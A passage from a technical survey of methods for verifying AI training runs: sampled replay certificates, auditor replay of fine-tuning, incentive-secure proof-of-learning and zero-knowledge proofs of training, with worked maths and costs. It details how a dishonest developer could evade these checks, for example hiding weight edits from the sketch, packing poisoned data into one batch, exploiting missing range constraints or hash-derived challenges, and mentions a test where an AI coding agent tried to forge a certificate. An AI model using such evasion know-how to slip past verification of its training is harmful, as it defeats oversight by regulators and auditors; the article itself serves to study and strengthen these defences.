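The lookup in the first step works only for literal text. A paraphrase or translation of a forbidden document gives different numbers.

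### The two theorems

Write θ_i for the weights before step i, s_i for the optimiser's state, d_i for the batch and f for the declared training step. A step is false if

(θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) ≠ f(θ_i, s_i, d_i)

The first theorem concerns completeness. If the certificate contains no false steps and commits to the final model, then

Pr[verifier accepts] = 1

An honest prover never fails verification, whereas in the 2021 scheme every replayed stretch carried a small risk of wrongful rejection. The theorem assumes that f is deterministic. Determinism is easier to achieve here than in the schemes with an outside verifier, because the replay uses the same processor and compiled program as the original step.

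The second theorem concerns soundness. If at least k steps are false, then

Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ εᵏ

where ε is an upper limit on the probability that one false step escapes. If every step is valid but the prover presents a different final model, he can succeed only by finding two models with the same hash, which the theorem assumes he can't do.

The value of ε depends on the sketch. Like the locality-sensitive hashes that Jia and colleagues suggested, the sketch misses some changes to the weights, but Liu and Sharma prove that any change it misses must alter many weights.

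Suppose the sketch of a row of 1,000 weights consists of ten weighted sums. If the prover changes one weight, all ten sums change. He can restore the first sum by adjusting a second weight, but the other nine will still be wrong. Each further sum he restores requires altering another weight, so a change that preserves all ten must alter at least 11 weights. In general, let δ be the change to one row, and let the l columns of Q hold the coefficients of the sums. The sketch stays the same only if δQ = 0, which is a set of l equations. Liu and Sharma generate Q from random numbers, so any l of its rows are linearly independent with probability 1. If δ had l or fewer non-zero entries, the equations would then force those entries to be zero, so a change that preserves the sketch must alter at least l + 1 weights.

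This is why each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight, since the more weights the prover has altered, the more likely the comparison is to land on one of them. If p is the share of steps replayed, N the number of weights in the model and G the smallest number of weights that a change hidden from the sketch must touch, then, apart from a negligible term for broken hashes,

ε = 1 − p · G/N

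For large models this limit is very weak. Suppose a model has 100 million weights and the prover alters 11 of them in one row. A replay has an 11 in 100 million chance of hitting an altered weight, and replays happen only 1 per cent of the time, so the chance of exposing the step is about one in a billion. Repeating the alteration in 300 steps raises the chance of exposure to about three in ten million. Even if the prover altered 11 weights in every row of 1,000 weights, each such step would be exposed only about once in 9,000 attempts.

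The much better figure of 0.99 per step applies only to false steps that any replay is sure to expose. These normally include training on undeclared data if the optimiser keeps running averages, as most do for language models. Different data produce different gradients, which change the averages, and the replay compares those in full. The figure does not apply to a direct edit to the weights that avoids detection by the sketch.

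### How many false steps escape

A 1 per cent check rate gives the following results for false steps that a replay is sure to expose. The last column shows the average number of complete runs a prover would need before one passed.

| False steps | Probability that all escape | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 69 | 50% | 2 |
| 300 | 5% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

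The number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a prover's chance of avoiding detection depends on the number of false steps rather than their share of the run. A prover with 300 false steps is caught about 95 per cent of the time whether the run has 30,000 steps or three million, but the verifier must replay 100 times as many steps for the longer run.

A single false step is a realistic case because its damage can last. If a prover alters the weights once and then trains honestly from the altered weights, every later step is valid. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) make this point about audits of fine-tuning in *ReplayAudit*. A verifier who checks single steps finds the fraud only if she draws the false one. If she instead replays from the nearest earlier checkpoint up to the step she has drawn, she also catches a false step in between. In the paper's example, ten random checks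 among 200 steps expose a single false step 5 per cent of the time. If drawing any of five steps would make her replay the false one, this rises to about 23 per cent, but the replays are longer.

The table's last column matters because a prover whose run fails might start again. Liu and Sharma rule this out by assuming that the verifier registers one attempt for each run's random number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. They add that even without this rule, cheating would take about 100 full training runs at a 1 per cent check rate, but that estimate doesn't follow from their formula. A prover with one false step usually passes the first time. One with 300 needs about 20 attempts, many of which he could abandon early, so the registration rule is essential.

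The theorem also does not cover training done before the record began. Liu and Sharma allow any starting weights so that the scheme works for fine-tuning. They assume that the verifier can inspect these weights. A developer could train on forbidden data in private and declare the resulting weights as the starting point. To prevent this, the verifier would have to demand either a record for the starting model or starting weights derived from a seed.

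### Tests on language models

Liu and Sharma altered training data by replacing declared sequences with undeclared ones, adding sequences, and leaving some out. They replayed 1 per cent of steps and detected each kind of change almost every time at the rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The results closely matched the theory. They also made random changes to the weights of a 100-million-weight model and detected nearly all of them.

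Liu and Sharma compared their scheme with two alternatives. The memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues were reasonably fast but could not reliably detect added data. The second alternative was based on *Probabilistic Audits for Verifiable Training and Outcome Improvement in Decentralized Learning* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026), which describes saving checkpoints and replaying random parts of training. Liu and Sharma tested a simple version that copies the full training state out of the graphics processor's memory and challenges random steps. Their own scheme was much faster because it uses the sketch instead of a full copy of the weights.

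The headline test trained a model with 2.02 billion weights, split between two H100 processors. The scheme increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. This setting favours the scheme, because the recording program can copy the optimiser's state while the processors wait for data from each other during each step. The measurements covered 100 million tokens of training, a tiny fraction of the amount needed to fully train a model of this size. The certificate grows with the model, but the verifier can check it as it arrives, using one processor core and a constant amount of memory.

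The data tests spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which produces many false steps. A prover who packed them into one batch would produce a single false step and escape detection 99 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples. The detection results don't cover whether poisoning would work as well with the altered sequences in one batch as with them spread over the run.

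Liu and Sharma tested an attack on the sketch, whose coefficients are public. Starting from an honestly trained model with 100 million weights, they changed its answers on one set of short texts while trying to preserve them on another. They changed the weights only in directions that leave the weighted sums unaltered. Every altered model they report still failed the comparison at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

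That is weaker evidence than it seems. If the sketch has 1 per cent as many columns as the weight matrix, an attacker can change each row along 99 per cent of its independent directions without altering the sums. In exact arithmetic the attack could not have failed, so rounding or some detail of the optimiser must have exposed it, and a more careful attacker might avoid both. The experiment also compares the sums within a tolerance, whereas the protocol compares their hashes, which differ if the sums differ at all. Hashing would make the attack harder, but a verifier whose processor rounds the sums differently might reject an honest model.

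### Who controls the recording program?

All of these results assume that the recording program works as designed, which is an axiom of the soundness theorem. A second axiom is that the program ensures each step starts with the weights from the end of the previous step. Comparing sketches would not be enough to ensure this, because the prover could change the weights between steps without changing the sums.

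Liu and Sharma propose two ways to justify the axioms. For the formal version, they link the recording program to the rest of the system through a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is software that runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that the program turned specific inputs into specific outputs. The prover can't fake the proof, even if he runs the software on his own computer.

The version Liu and Sharma built and timed uses obfuscation instead. The recording program contains a small virtual machine with its secret keys scrambled into its code, a technique called white-box cryptography. They assume that the prover can't imitate this machine, extract its code, or modify it without spoiling the certificate, and they call this an engineering assumption. Part of the program also runs in the same Python interpreter as the prover's code, which could tamper with it. They describe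 their protection against this as a best effort.

They tested the obfuscation only by asking an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to reverse-engineer the program and forge a certificate. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They say that this was not a professional security audit, and a developer with months to work and a billion-dollar model at stake would be a far stronger opponent.

| Result | What it depends on |
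|---|---|
| Soundness theorem | Secure hashes and signatures, a correct recording program, continuity of the weights, one attempt per run |
| Detection of altered data and weights | A recording program that nobody has tampered with |
| 19 per cent more time, 11 per cent more memory | The fast version with obfuscated code |
| Protection against a prover who attacks the recording program | Obfuscation in the fast version; a cryptographic proof in the formal one |

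Liu and Sharma therefore measured the speed of one version and proved theorems about an idealised version of the other. In the formal version, the virtual machine proves that the recording program hashed and compared its inputs correctly, but those inputs come from a graphics processor that the prover controls, so he could supply a false replay. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover the replayed training steps, which would take vastly more computation. Liu and Sharma describe the part that needs trust as hashing steps that take little computation, so the correctness of the replay still rests on the axiom.

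Trusted hardware could replace the obfuscation. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. It also signs a statement of which program is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The prover could then not read the recording program's keys or change its code, as long as the manufacturer is honest and nobody breaks into the enclave. The protection would have to extend to the graphics processor, because the replay happens there. AFTUNE, a scheme by Jin and colleagues (2026), uses an enclave to help check samples of fine-tuning, and Xia and colleagues list trust in the enclave as the assumption AFTUNE depends on. Shavit's proposal to log weights through a chip's firmware also depends on the manufacturer.

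### Replay by an outside auditor

Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by having an auditor replay the training on her own processor instead of the prover's machine. Their scheme is for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a language model. At each step, the provider commits to the batch, the training state, the loss and the size of the update. He also saves a full checkpoint every few steps, and he seals the whole record when training ends. The steps to check are chosen only after the record is sealed, and in the full design they are drawn using a public source of random numbers. The auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, replays the training up to the selected step, and requires an exact match.

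The auditor no longer has to trust any software on the provider's machine, but she needs access to the checkpoints and the training data, as well as the same type of processor and the same software as the provider. Making training exactly repeatable also slowed it by 13 to 50 per cent for a seven-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from the deterministic settings. Hashing the state and committing to it added less than 1 per cent.

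In a test on a model of that size, Xia and colleagues planted three frauds in 100 steps of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They reported a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. A random draw of ten steps included step 35, and the auditor rejected the record at that step. By then the audit had replayed 34 steps and taken 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The random audit did not expose the other two frauds, but separate checks targeting those steps did.

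Xia and colleagues also tried to make the draw more efficient by assigning 80 per cent of the checks to the 15 per cent of steps with the most unusual reported losses and update sizes. For five steps with a learning rate four times too high, this reduced the number of checks needed for a 90 per cent chance of drawing a false step from 37 to 12, and the time for a full audit by 49 per cent. For five skipped updates, none of which looked unusual, it raised the number of checks from 37 to 46 and the time by 38 per cent. They calculated these numbers knowing where the frauds were, which an auditor would not know. The provider also writes the reports that determine which steps look unusual, so he can smooth them. Part of the draw does not depend on the reports, and this keeps the scheme from failing as the largest-updates rule did.

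### Making cheating unprofitable

A verifier may not need to catch every false step if a prover who cares only about money earns the most by training honestly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this the aim of *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, in place of the usual aim of detecting fraud. They designed the scheme for blockchains, where participants earn rewards for computation, and want that computation to be useful training.

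The protocol fixes the prover's random seed. The prover divides the run into T stages and publishes a hash of the weights after each one. The verifier then picks α stages at random, receives the weights from before and after each, and replays those stages. Zhao and colleagues require the results to match. They address differences between processors only in a footnote, where they suggest high precision and a very small tolerance.

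In their model, honest training costs M and earns a reward R. A prover who trains only a share ρ of the stages honestly spends ρM, because they assume that faking a stage costs nothing. He passes with probability Q(ρ). If the verifier catches him, he loses the reward and pays a penalty of γR. Without competition from other provers, his expected profit is

u(ρ) = Q(ρ) · R − (1 − Q(ρ)) · γR − ρM

The scheme is incentive-secure if u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1, and honest training has to make a profit.

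Suppose honest training costs M, the reward is 2M, there is no penalty, and an honest verifier checks one stage out of 1,000 at random. A prover who computes a share ρ of the stages and fakes the rest passes with probability ρ, so his expected profit is 2ρM − ρM = ρM, which is highest when ρ = 1. Faking a single stage saves him M/1,000 in computation but lowers his expected reward by 2M/1,000. One check is therefore enough to deter him, although it would miss a single fake stage 99.9 per cent of the time.

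The general theorem covers provers who compete to finish first and so are more tempted to take shortcuts. Without a penalty, the sufficient number of checks grows logarithmically with the number of stages. For the same reward, an honest verifier and no competition, the formula gives 16 checks for 1,000 stages and 30 for a million. With a penalty comparable to the reward, a fixed number of checks is enough for a run of any length.

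Verifiers also need an incentive to be honest. If nobody cheats, a verifier who reports "success" without checking gets the same result as one who checks, and avoids the computation. Zhao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can keep both sides honest if verifiers report only success or failure. They therefore have the prover train some stages with one of two alternative seeds and commit to which stages these are. The change of seed doesn't harm the model. Verifiers earn money for identifying the marked stages and lose money for wrong reports. Five verifiers check the same stages, and the majority decides the result.

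In tests on two small image-recognition tasks with 1,000 stages, checking 50 stages took each verifier 6.1 per cent of the training time and exposed almost all of the partly faked runs.

The result holds only if the prover cares about nothing except the reward, the penalty and the cost of computation. He may also benefit from a false model, for example by hiding a backdoor or using forbidden data. With 1,000 stages, 16 checks, a reward of 2M and no penalty, faking one stage lowers his expected profit by about 3 per cent of M. If M, the cost of the original training, is $10 million, any secret benefit above roughly $310,000 makes the fraud worthwhile.

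Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a fallback guarantee for provers with outside motives. If such a prover fakes more than

(2T/α) · ln(1/q)

stages, he passes with a probability of at most q. For 1,000 stages and 50 checks, this keeps the probability below 5 per cent only once he has faked about 120 stages. To limit the harm from fewer, they suggest looking for unusually large changes in the weights. The prover would publish a small random projection of the weights, with the direction drawn from a hash of his finished record so that he could not know it during training. They leave the details to future work, and a prover who kept his false updates small would still get through.

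A regulator could instead set the penalty according to what the developer stands to gain. Suppose the developer keeps the benefit of a fraud that goes undetected, but loses the benefit and pays a fine if the fraud is caught. At Liu and Sharma's check rate, a fine of just over 5 per cent of the benefit would deter the developer from 300 false steps, if replaying any one of them were sure to expose it. Deterring a single such step would require a fine of 99 times the benefit.

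## How can the whole of training be proved cryptographically?

A verifier who replays a sample of the training steps has to infer that the rest were done correctly, and she needs to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step, and she can check it without training anything or seeing the data or the weights. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined this kind of proof in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built one for a simple model. Other researchers soon extended it to neural networks with ten million weights.

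### What the prover claims

Let Train be a public training algorithm, including the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. It takes a dataset D and a random seed s, and returns weights W. The prover publishes three commitments and claims to know values for which all of the following hold:

c_D = Com(D; r₁), c_s = Com(s; r₂), c_W = Com(W; r₃)

W = Train(D, s)

The strings r₁, r₂ and r₃ are secret random values that prevent the commitments from revealing their contents. The verifier sees only the commitments and the algorithm. Garg and colleagues put the data and the randomness into one commitment, but their claim is otherwise the same. The proof must be complete, so that an honest prover always passes, and sound, so that a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of passing with a false claim. It must also be zero-knowledge, which means that a program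 with neither the data nor the weights could produce messages that the verifier cannot tell from real ones.

With some commitment schemes, every commitment has, in principle, an opening to any dataset, and the scheme is binding only because nobody can compute a second opening. A suitable dataset would then exist for every commitment, so soundness must require more than its existence. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), which proves the training of decision trees, therefore requires knowledge soundness, which means that a prover whose proof passes must actually hold a suitable dataset and model.

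Replaying a sample of training steps can easily miss a single false one. In a proof of the whole training run, however, one false step makes the whole claim false, so the prover cannot produce a proof that passes without breaking the cryptography, no matter how much the prover spends.

### From decimals to whole numbers

Proof systems work in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some large prime p. Arithmetic wraps around to 0 at p, as hours do on a clock, so p − 5 represents −5.

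Training uses decimals, which the prover has to convert to whole numbers. In *zkDL*, a system for proving the training of neural networks, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) multiply every number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and round the result. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and a weight of −0.25 becomes −16,384. Their product, −536,870,912, has been scaled by 65,536 twice, so the prover has to divide it by 65,536 once to get −8,192, which represents −0.125.

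Dividing and rounding are awkward because a finite field has only exact arithmetic. The prover therefore supplies the quotient q and the remainder r, and the proof checks that the divisor times q, plus r, equals the original number. This check alone can accept a wrong answer. Suppose the field has p = 97 elements and the prover has to divide 7 by 4. The correct answer is 1 with remainder 3, but 74 with remainder 2 also passes, because 4 × 74 + 2 = 298, which equals 7 modulo 97. The proof must therefore also include range checks, which show that r lies between 0 and 3 and that q is small enough to keep 4q + r below 97.

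Integer arithmetic also makes training repeatable, because integer sums are the same in any order on any machine. The proof therefore needs no tolerance for numerical differences.

However, the developer has to train the model in this fixed-point arithmetic. At a scale of 65,536, the smallest step is about 0.000015, so an update of 0.000001 rounds to zero. Melissaris and colleagues found that their fixed-point decision trees came within 1 per cent of the accuracy of the ordinary version, but decision trees, unlike neural networks, do not learn through many tiny updates. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a research page at the University of Waterloo, lists deep learning in fixed-point arithmetic as a direction for future work.

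### A training step as a list of equations

A fully connected network is a series of layers. Each one multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let A₀ be the batch, Y the correct answers and W_l the weights of layer l. Leaving out the rescaling, the forward pass consists of

Z_l = A_{l−1} W_l and A_l = ReLU(Z_l)

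for each layer, except that the last one has no ReLU. The backward pass computes how the loss depends on each layer's output. With a squared-error loss, it starts from the last layer, L, and works back:

G_L = Z_L − Y

G_l = G_{l+1} W_{l+1}ᵀ, with a zero wherever Z_l is negative

The superscript ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Finally, the update is

W_l(new) = W_l − η · A_{l−1}ᵀ G_l

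where η is the learning rate. If every equation holds for every layer, the prover carried out the step correctly. Apart from ReLU and the rescaling, the step consists of matrix products, additions and subtractions. The prover commits to the matrices and then has to show that they fit the equations.

### Replacing a matrix product with a random check

The verifier could check a product by recomputing it, but that would be replay, and she would have to see the matrices. The sumcheck protocol lets her check it at a few random points instead. Suppose the prover claims that XY = Z, with

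| X | | Y | | Z | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 43 | 50 |

The prover commits to all three matrices. The verifier then draws two random numbers, say u = 3 for rows and v = 2 for columns. Blending two rows with u gives (1 − u) times the first plus u times the second, so u = 0 gives the first row, u = 1 gives the second, and other values mix the two. Blending columns with v works the same way.

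1. Blending the rows of X with u = 3 gives −2 · (1, 2) + 3 · (3, 4) = (7, 8).
2. Blending the columns of Y with v = 2 gives −1 · (5, 7) + 2 · (6, 8) = (7, 9).
3. Blending Z both ways gives 2 · 19 − 4 · 22 − 3 · 43 + 6 · 50 = 121.

If Z is correct, the third result must equal the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the first two, and 7 · 7 + 8 · 9 is 121. If the prover had changed the 50 in Z to 51, the blend of Z would have been 127 instead of 121. In general, that error shifts the blend by u · v, so it goes undetected only if u or v is 0. With p near 2²⁵⁵, as in zkDL, this practically never happens.

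So far she has replaced the four entries of Z with one number, but she still has to check a sum of two products. The prover sends her a formula that blends these two terms as well:

g(t) = (7 + t)(7 + 2t) = 49 + 21t + 2t²

At t = 0 it gives the first term, 49, and at t = 1 the second, 72. She checks that they add up to 121, then draws another random number, say t = 5, and computes g(5) = 204. To support a total of 127, a prover would have to send a different formula, and two different quadratic formulas agree at at most two values of t.

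She now needs only two numbers, the blends of X and Y at the points she chose. They are 12 and 17, and 12 × 17 = 204. The prover opens both with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a whole table and lets him later prove the value of any blend of it without revealing the entries. In the zero-knowledge version, he also masks the numbers he sends so that they don't leak information about the matrices.

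Larger matrices need only a few more rounds. For a batch of 64 examples and a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, the product takes 67 million multiplications. The verifier draws 16 random numbers to blend Z, and ten rounds reduce a sum of 1,024 terms to a single term. The prover sends three numbers in each round. A false product passes with probability at most 36/p, or roughly 1 in 2²⁵⁰.

### Nonlinear functions

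ReLU does not fit into an equation made of additions and multiplications, because it depends on whether a number is negative. The usual solution is a table. In two widely used tools for proving facts about finished models, the table lists every possible input of the function with its output, and the prover shows that each input–output pair in his computation appears in the table (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*).

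He does this without revealing which rows he used. Take a tiny table for ReLU with the rows (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and suppose the computation used the second-to-last kind of input never, the pair (−1, 0) once and the pair (2, 2) twice. The prover commits to his pairs and to how often each row occurs. The verifier then draws a random number β and turns each pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy. With β = 10, the rows become −1, 0, 11 and 22. She draws another random number α, and the prover shows that

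1/(α + 22) + 1/(α − 1) + 1/(α + 22) = 1/(α − 1) + 2/(α + 22)

The left side has one term per pair in the computation, and the right side has one term per row, multiplied by that row's count. If he had used the false pair (−1, 1), the left side would contain 1/(α + 9), which nothing on the right could match, and the two sides would differ for almost every α.

A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, which is manageable, but one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion. Programs therefore rescale numbers first or split them into digits. One of the tools Xue and colleagues studied, ezkl, uses digits from 0 to 16,383 by default and checks each against a table.

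In zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, the prover instead commits to every binary digit of every number that enters a ReLU. To show that each digit b is 0 or 1, the prover proves that b · (b − 1) = 0. The leading digit gives the sign, so multiplying a number by one minus that digit sets negative numbers to zero. The same digit determines which gradients to set to zero in the backward pass. This is exact, but the prover must commit to dozens of digits for each number. According to the Waterloo page, table lookups have superseded this method.

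### Joining the steps

Correct proofs of each step do not prove the whole run if the prover can change the weights between steps. To prevent this, the proofs for steps t and t + 1 refer to the same commitment to the weights between them. Because the commitment is binding, the prover cannot use one set of weights as the output of step t and another as the input of step t + 1. Liu and Sharma had to assume this continuity, but here it follows from the commitments. The same method links the batches to the committed dataset, the starting weights to the seed, and each layer to the next.

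Once commitments fix all the intermediate values, the prover no longer has to prove the training steps in the order they ran. Sun and colleagues therefore stack similar matrix products from different layers and steps and prove them together. An extra set of random numbers combines the stack into a single product, which needs only a few more rounds of sumcheck. For a stack of 1,024 products, one proof with ten extra rounds replaces 1,024 separate proofs. The prover has to keep the intermediate values of all the stacked steps until the proof is finished.

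Melissaris and colleagues prove that decision trees were trained correctly without repeating the training procedure inside the proof. The prover already has the finished model, so he only has to show that each tree is the one the procedure would have produced, and he can do this for all the trees in parallel.

Stacking shortens the proof, but the proof still grows with the length of the run. Recursion removes this growth. Checking a proof is a computation, usually a much smaller one than a training step, so the prover can write the check as equations too. At step 2, he proves both that he carried out step 2 correctly and that he has a proof for step 1 that the verifier would have accepted. At step 3, he proves that he carried out step 3 correctly and has a valid proof for everything up to step 2, and so on. The verifier checks only the last proof, which stays the same length however many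 steps the run has.

Expressing a complete verifier as equations adds work to every step. A technique known as accumulation, or folding, postpones most of it. For two claims of the form a · x₁ = c₁ and a · x₂ = c₂, the verifier draws a random r and replaces both with

a · (x₁ + r x₂) = c₁ + r c₂

which is almost certainly false if either claim is false. The prover keeps folding new claims into the old one, and only the final claim needs a full check. Equations that multiply two unknown values need correction terms, but the principle is the same. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses accumulation to combine many small proofs about a finished model.

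### Three early systems

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of features and has no hidden layers. They had found general-purpose proof systems unsuitable. Other researchers had earlier tried to prove the training of a linear model, but ran out of memory with only 2,000 data points.

Their design combines succinct proofs with MPC-in-the-head. The prover splits the data into shares that reveal nothing individually, simulates 512 parties carrying out the training on these shares, and commits to a record of everything each party saw. The verifier picks 64 parties at random, and the prover opens their records so that she can check whether they followed the rules. Rounding is easy in this setting, while sumcheck and polynomial commitments compress the long sums. By Garg and colleagues' formula, the random selection misses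 a cheat with a probability of about 1 in 2⁶⁴. That is ample if the verifier picks the parties, but the margin is smaller if the prover derives the choice from a hash, because he can then try again.

They tested it on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data, using a single processor thread on a cloud machine with 512 GB of memory. The main proof took 518 seconds. Showing that the shares matched the committed data took another 3,690 seconds, but the prover can reuse that part for other models trained on the same data. The verifier needed 27 seconds for both. The researchers didn't implement a third part, which the prover can prepare before he has the data, and only estimated its size. Ordinary training took about one second, so even without the third part the proof took about 4,200 times as long.

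With zkDL, Sun and colleagues moved to neural networks and graphics processors. Their test network has eight hidden layers of 1,024 units and just over ten million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 and produced the proofs on an A100. A conventional proof that follows the order of the computation took 49 seconds per step. Combining the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and combining at least 16 steps reduced it to about 0.84 seconds per step.

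The often-quoted figure of less than a second per update is therefore an average over many updates, and proving a single update takes about six seconds. The Waterloo page lists one minute per update for a network of this size. That figure is close to the 49 seconds for the conventional proof, and may refer to that proof or to an earlier version of the system. Sun, Bai and colleagues published a journal version, also titled *zkDL*, in 2025.

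Stacking more steps sped up verification but not proving. With 16 steps per stack, verification took as long as proving. With 1,024, it dropped to 0.19 seconds per step, and the commitments and proof took up less than 9 kB per step. Sun and colleagues attribute the slow verification to the fact that it runs sequentially, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) added recursion in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. In their system, Kaizen, the prover publishes a commitment to the new weights after each iteration, with a proof that covers all the iterations so far. The prover doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. Kaizen uses a sumcheck-based proof for each iteration of gradient descent, and nests each proof inside the next using a method designed for proofs of this kind.

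The test used a ten-million-weight version of VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, with batches of 16. Proving each iteration took 15 minutes, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs, and added 1/27 as much memory. The proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of training length or dataset size.

| | Garg and colleagues | zkDL | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|---|
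| Model | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | Fully connected network, 10 million weights | VGG-11, 10 million weights |
| Work covered | One pass over 262,144 records | One step with 64 images, averaged over 1,024 steps | One iteration with 16 images |
| Proving time | 70 minutes, plus preparation | 0.86 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Size | Under 350 MB in total | 8.7 kB of commitments and 0.03 kB of proof | 1.63 MB for the whole run |
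| Verification time | 27 seconds, plus preparation | 0.19 seconds | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |

zkDL and Kaizen handle the same number of weights, yet their proving times differ by a factor of about 1,000. Part of the reason is the network. A convolutional layer applies each of its weights at many positions in the image, so the same number of weights takes far more multiplications. Kaizen also pays for recursion at every iteration, in return for a proof that doesn't grow.

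Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs in batches of 64 takes 156,400 steps. At zkDL's rates, the prover would need about 37 hours, and the verifier would need more than eight hours and receive about 1.4 GB. With Kaizen, verification would still take a fraction of a second, but proving a single pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16 would take about 33 days. Both times become far longer for large language models, which is why several later systems prove narrower claims.

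### What the guarantee rests on

All these proofs are sound only if the prover cannot solve certain mathematical problems. The commitments in zkDL depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is roughly the problem of finding an unknown exponent. A prover who could solve it could open a commitment to any weights. A large quantum computer could solve it, but Garg and colleagues rely mainly on hash functions, for which no comparable attack is known. Some polynomial commitments also need a setup where someone generates secret numbers and then destroys them, because anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. The scheme in zkDL does not need this setup.

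In the worked example, the verifier chose the random challenges u, v and t after the prover had committed. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover instead derives them from a hash. Security proofs for this step usually make a second assumption by treating the hash function's outputs as if they were truly random.

In 2025, cryptographers showed that generating the challenges with a hash function can fail for proof systems of the sumcheck family, even if the hash function has no known weakness. They constructed computations for which a prover could get a proof of a false result accepted. The attack needs a specially designed computation, so it does not show that anyone can forge a proof for an ordinary training program. But the verifier should not let the prover design the program freely, and recursive systems need particular care because the computation they prove may already contain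 the hash function. A live verifier who draws her own challenges avoids the problem.

Programming errors are probably the more immediate danger. The theorems show that the prover has values that satisfy the equations, but a programmer must make sure that only honest training satisfies them. If one range check is missing, the prover can claim that 7 divided by 4 is 74, as in the earlier example, and his proof will still be valid. Melissaris and colleagues report soundness gaps of this general kind in earlier proofs of training and inference, and say that the risk of deliberate overflow applies broadly to proofs about machine learning. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* describes another mistake, since fixed, in a verifier for linear regression that did not enforce consistency between the prediction errors and the labels.

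Programmers have a reason to leave checks out, since fewer checks can make proving faster. Xue and colleagues found that up to 48.7 per cent of the equations in the inference circuits they studied were redundant. Removing these with their tool reduced proving time by up to 72.8 per cent. But it can be unsafe to remove two checks together even when either could be removed alone. For example, if x + y = 10, checking that x lies between 0 and 10 ensures that y does too, and vice versa, so either check can be removed. If both were removed, x = 50 and y = −40 would pass.

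Xue and colleagues also note that attackers have forged transactions in deployed systems outside machine learning by exploiting missing constraints. A verifier would have trouble noticing such a forgery because she receives only the proof. Replay has no equivalent weakness, because an auditor who repeats a step sees the data and the weights. A regulator who relied on proofs would need independent experts to examine the constraints before accepting any proof.

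### What the claim leaves open

The relation W = Train(D, s) holds for any seed s the prover commits to, so he can train with a thousand seeds, keep the model he likes best and give a valid proof of that run. Garg and colleagues suggest that the verifier could generate the randomness instead. Deriving the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues do, would also limit the prover's choice if the proof included the hash calculation.

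A valid proof doesn't show when it was made, either. A thief who steals the data and the seed along with the model can produce the same proof as the owner, so they would need timestamps on their commitments to settle who owns the model. A thief who has only the weights must find a dataset and seed that produce exactly those weights. As with exact replay, nobody has proved that he can't.

The largest gap is that the verifier cannot check what the training data contains. The proof shows that the prover trained the committed model on the committed dataset D, and training on any example outside D would violate the proof's equations. But the verifier never sees D, so it cannot tell whether D included forbidden examples, such as stolen photographs, from the start.

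Someone therefore has to vouch for the data, or the prover has to prove more about them. Garg and colleagues suggest that a source could sign the data it supplies, and the prover could then show that he knows valid signatures for everything he used. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* combines a proof of training for simple models with a proof that every training record belongs to an authorised set, which remains private. Its tests of the combined system used credit-card records with up to 23 features, in batches of up to 256.

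Melissaris and colleagues mention the opposite kind of proof, which shows that certain protected content is absent from the data. Exact comparison misses close copies, so this proof needs a definition of similarity that the verifier accepts and the prover can express as equations. A signature shows who supplied a photograph, but not whether that party had the right to license it.

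## Why do full proofs cost so much for deep networks, and how far has the cost fallen?

At Kaizen's speed of 15 minutes per update, proving 10,000 updates takes about 104 days. At one second per update, slightly slower than zkDL's average, it takes less than three hours. Both figures come from networks of about ten million weights. Language models commonly have a thousand times as many and train for far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the full training process as computationally prohibitive for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Liu and Sharma also judge such proofs usually too slow to be practical.

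The main obstacle is the prover's work, not the verifier's work or the size of the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, timed six provers. The proofs they could measure ranged from a few kilobytes to 18 MB and took between a fraction of a second and 47 seconds to check. The slowest checks were for VeriLoRA, which proves single steps of LoRA fine-tuning. At about 40 seconds per step, checking 10,000 separate proofs would take four and a half days, so the prover would have to combine them.

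### Where the prover's time goes

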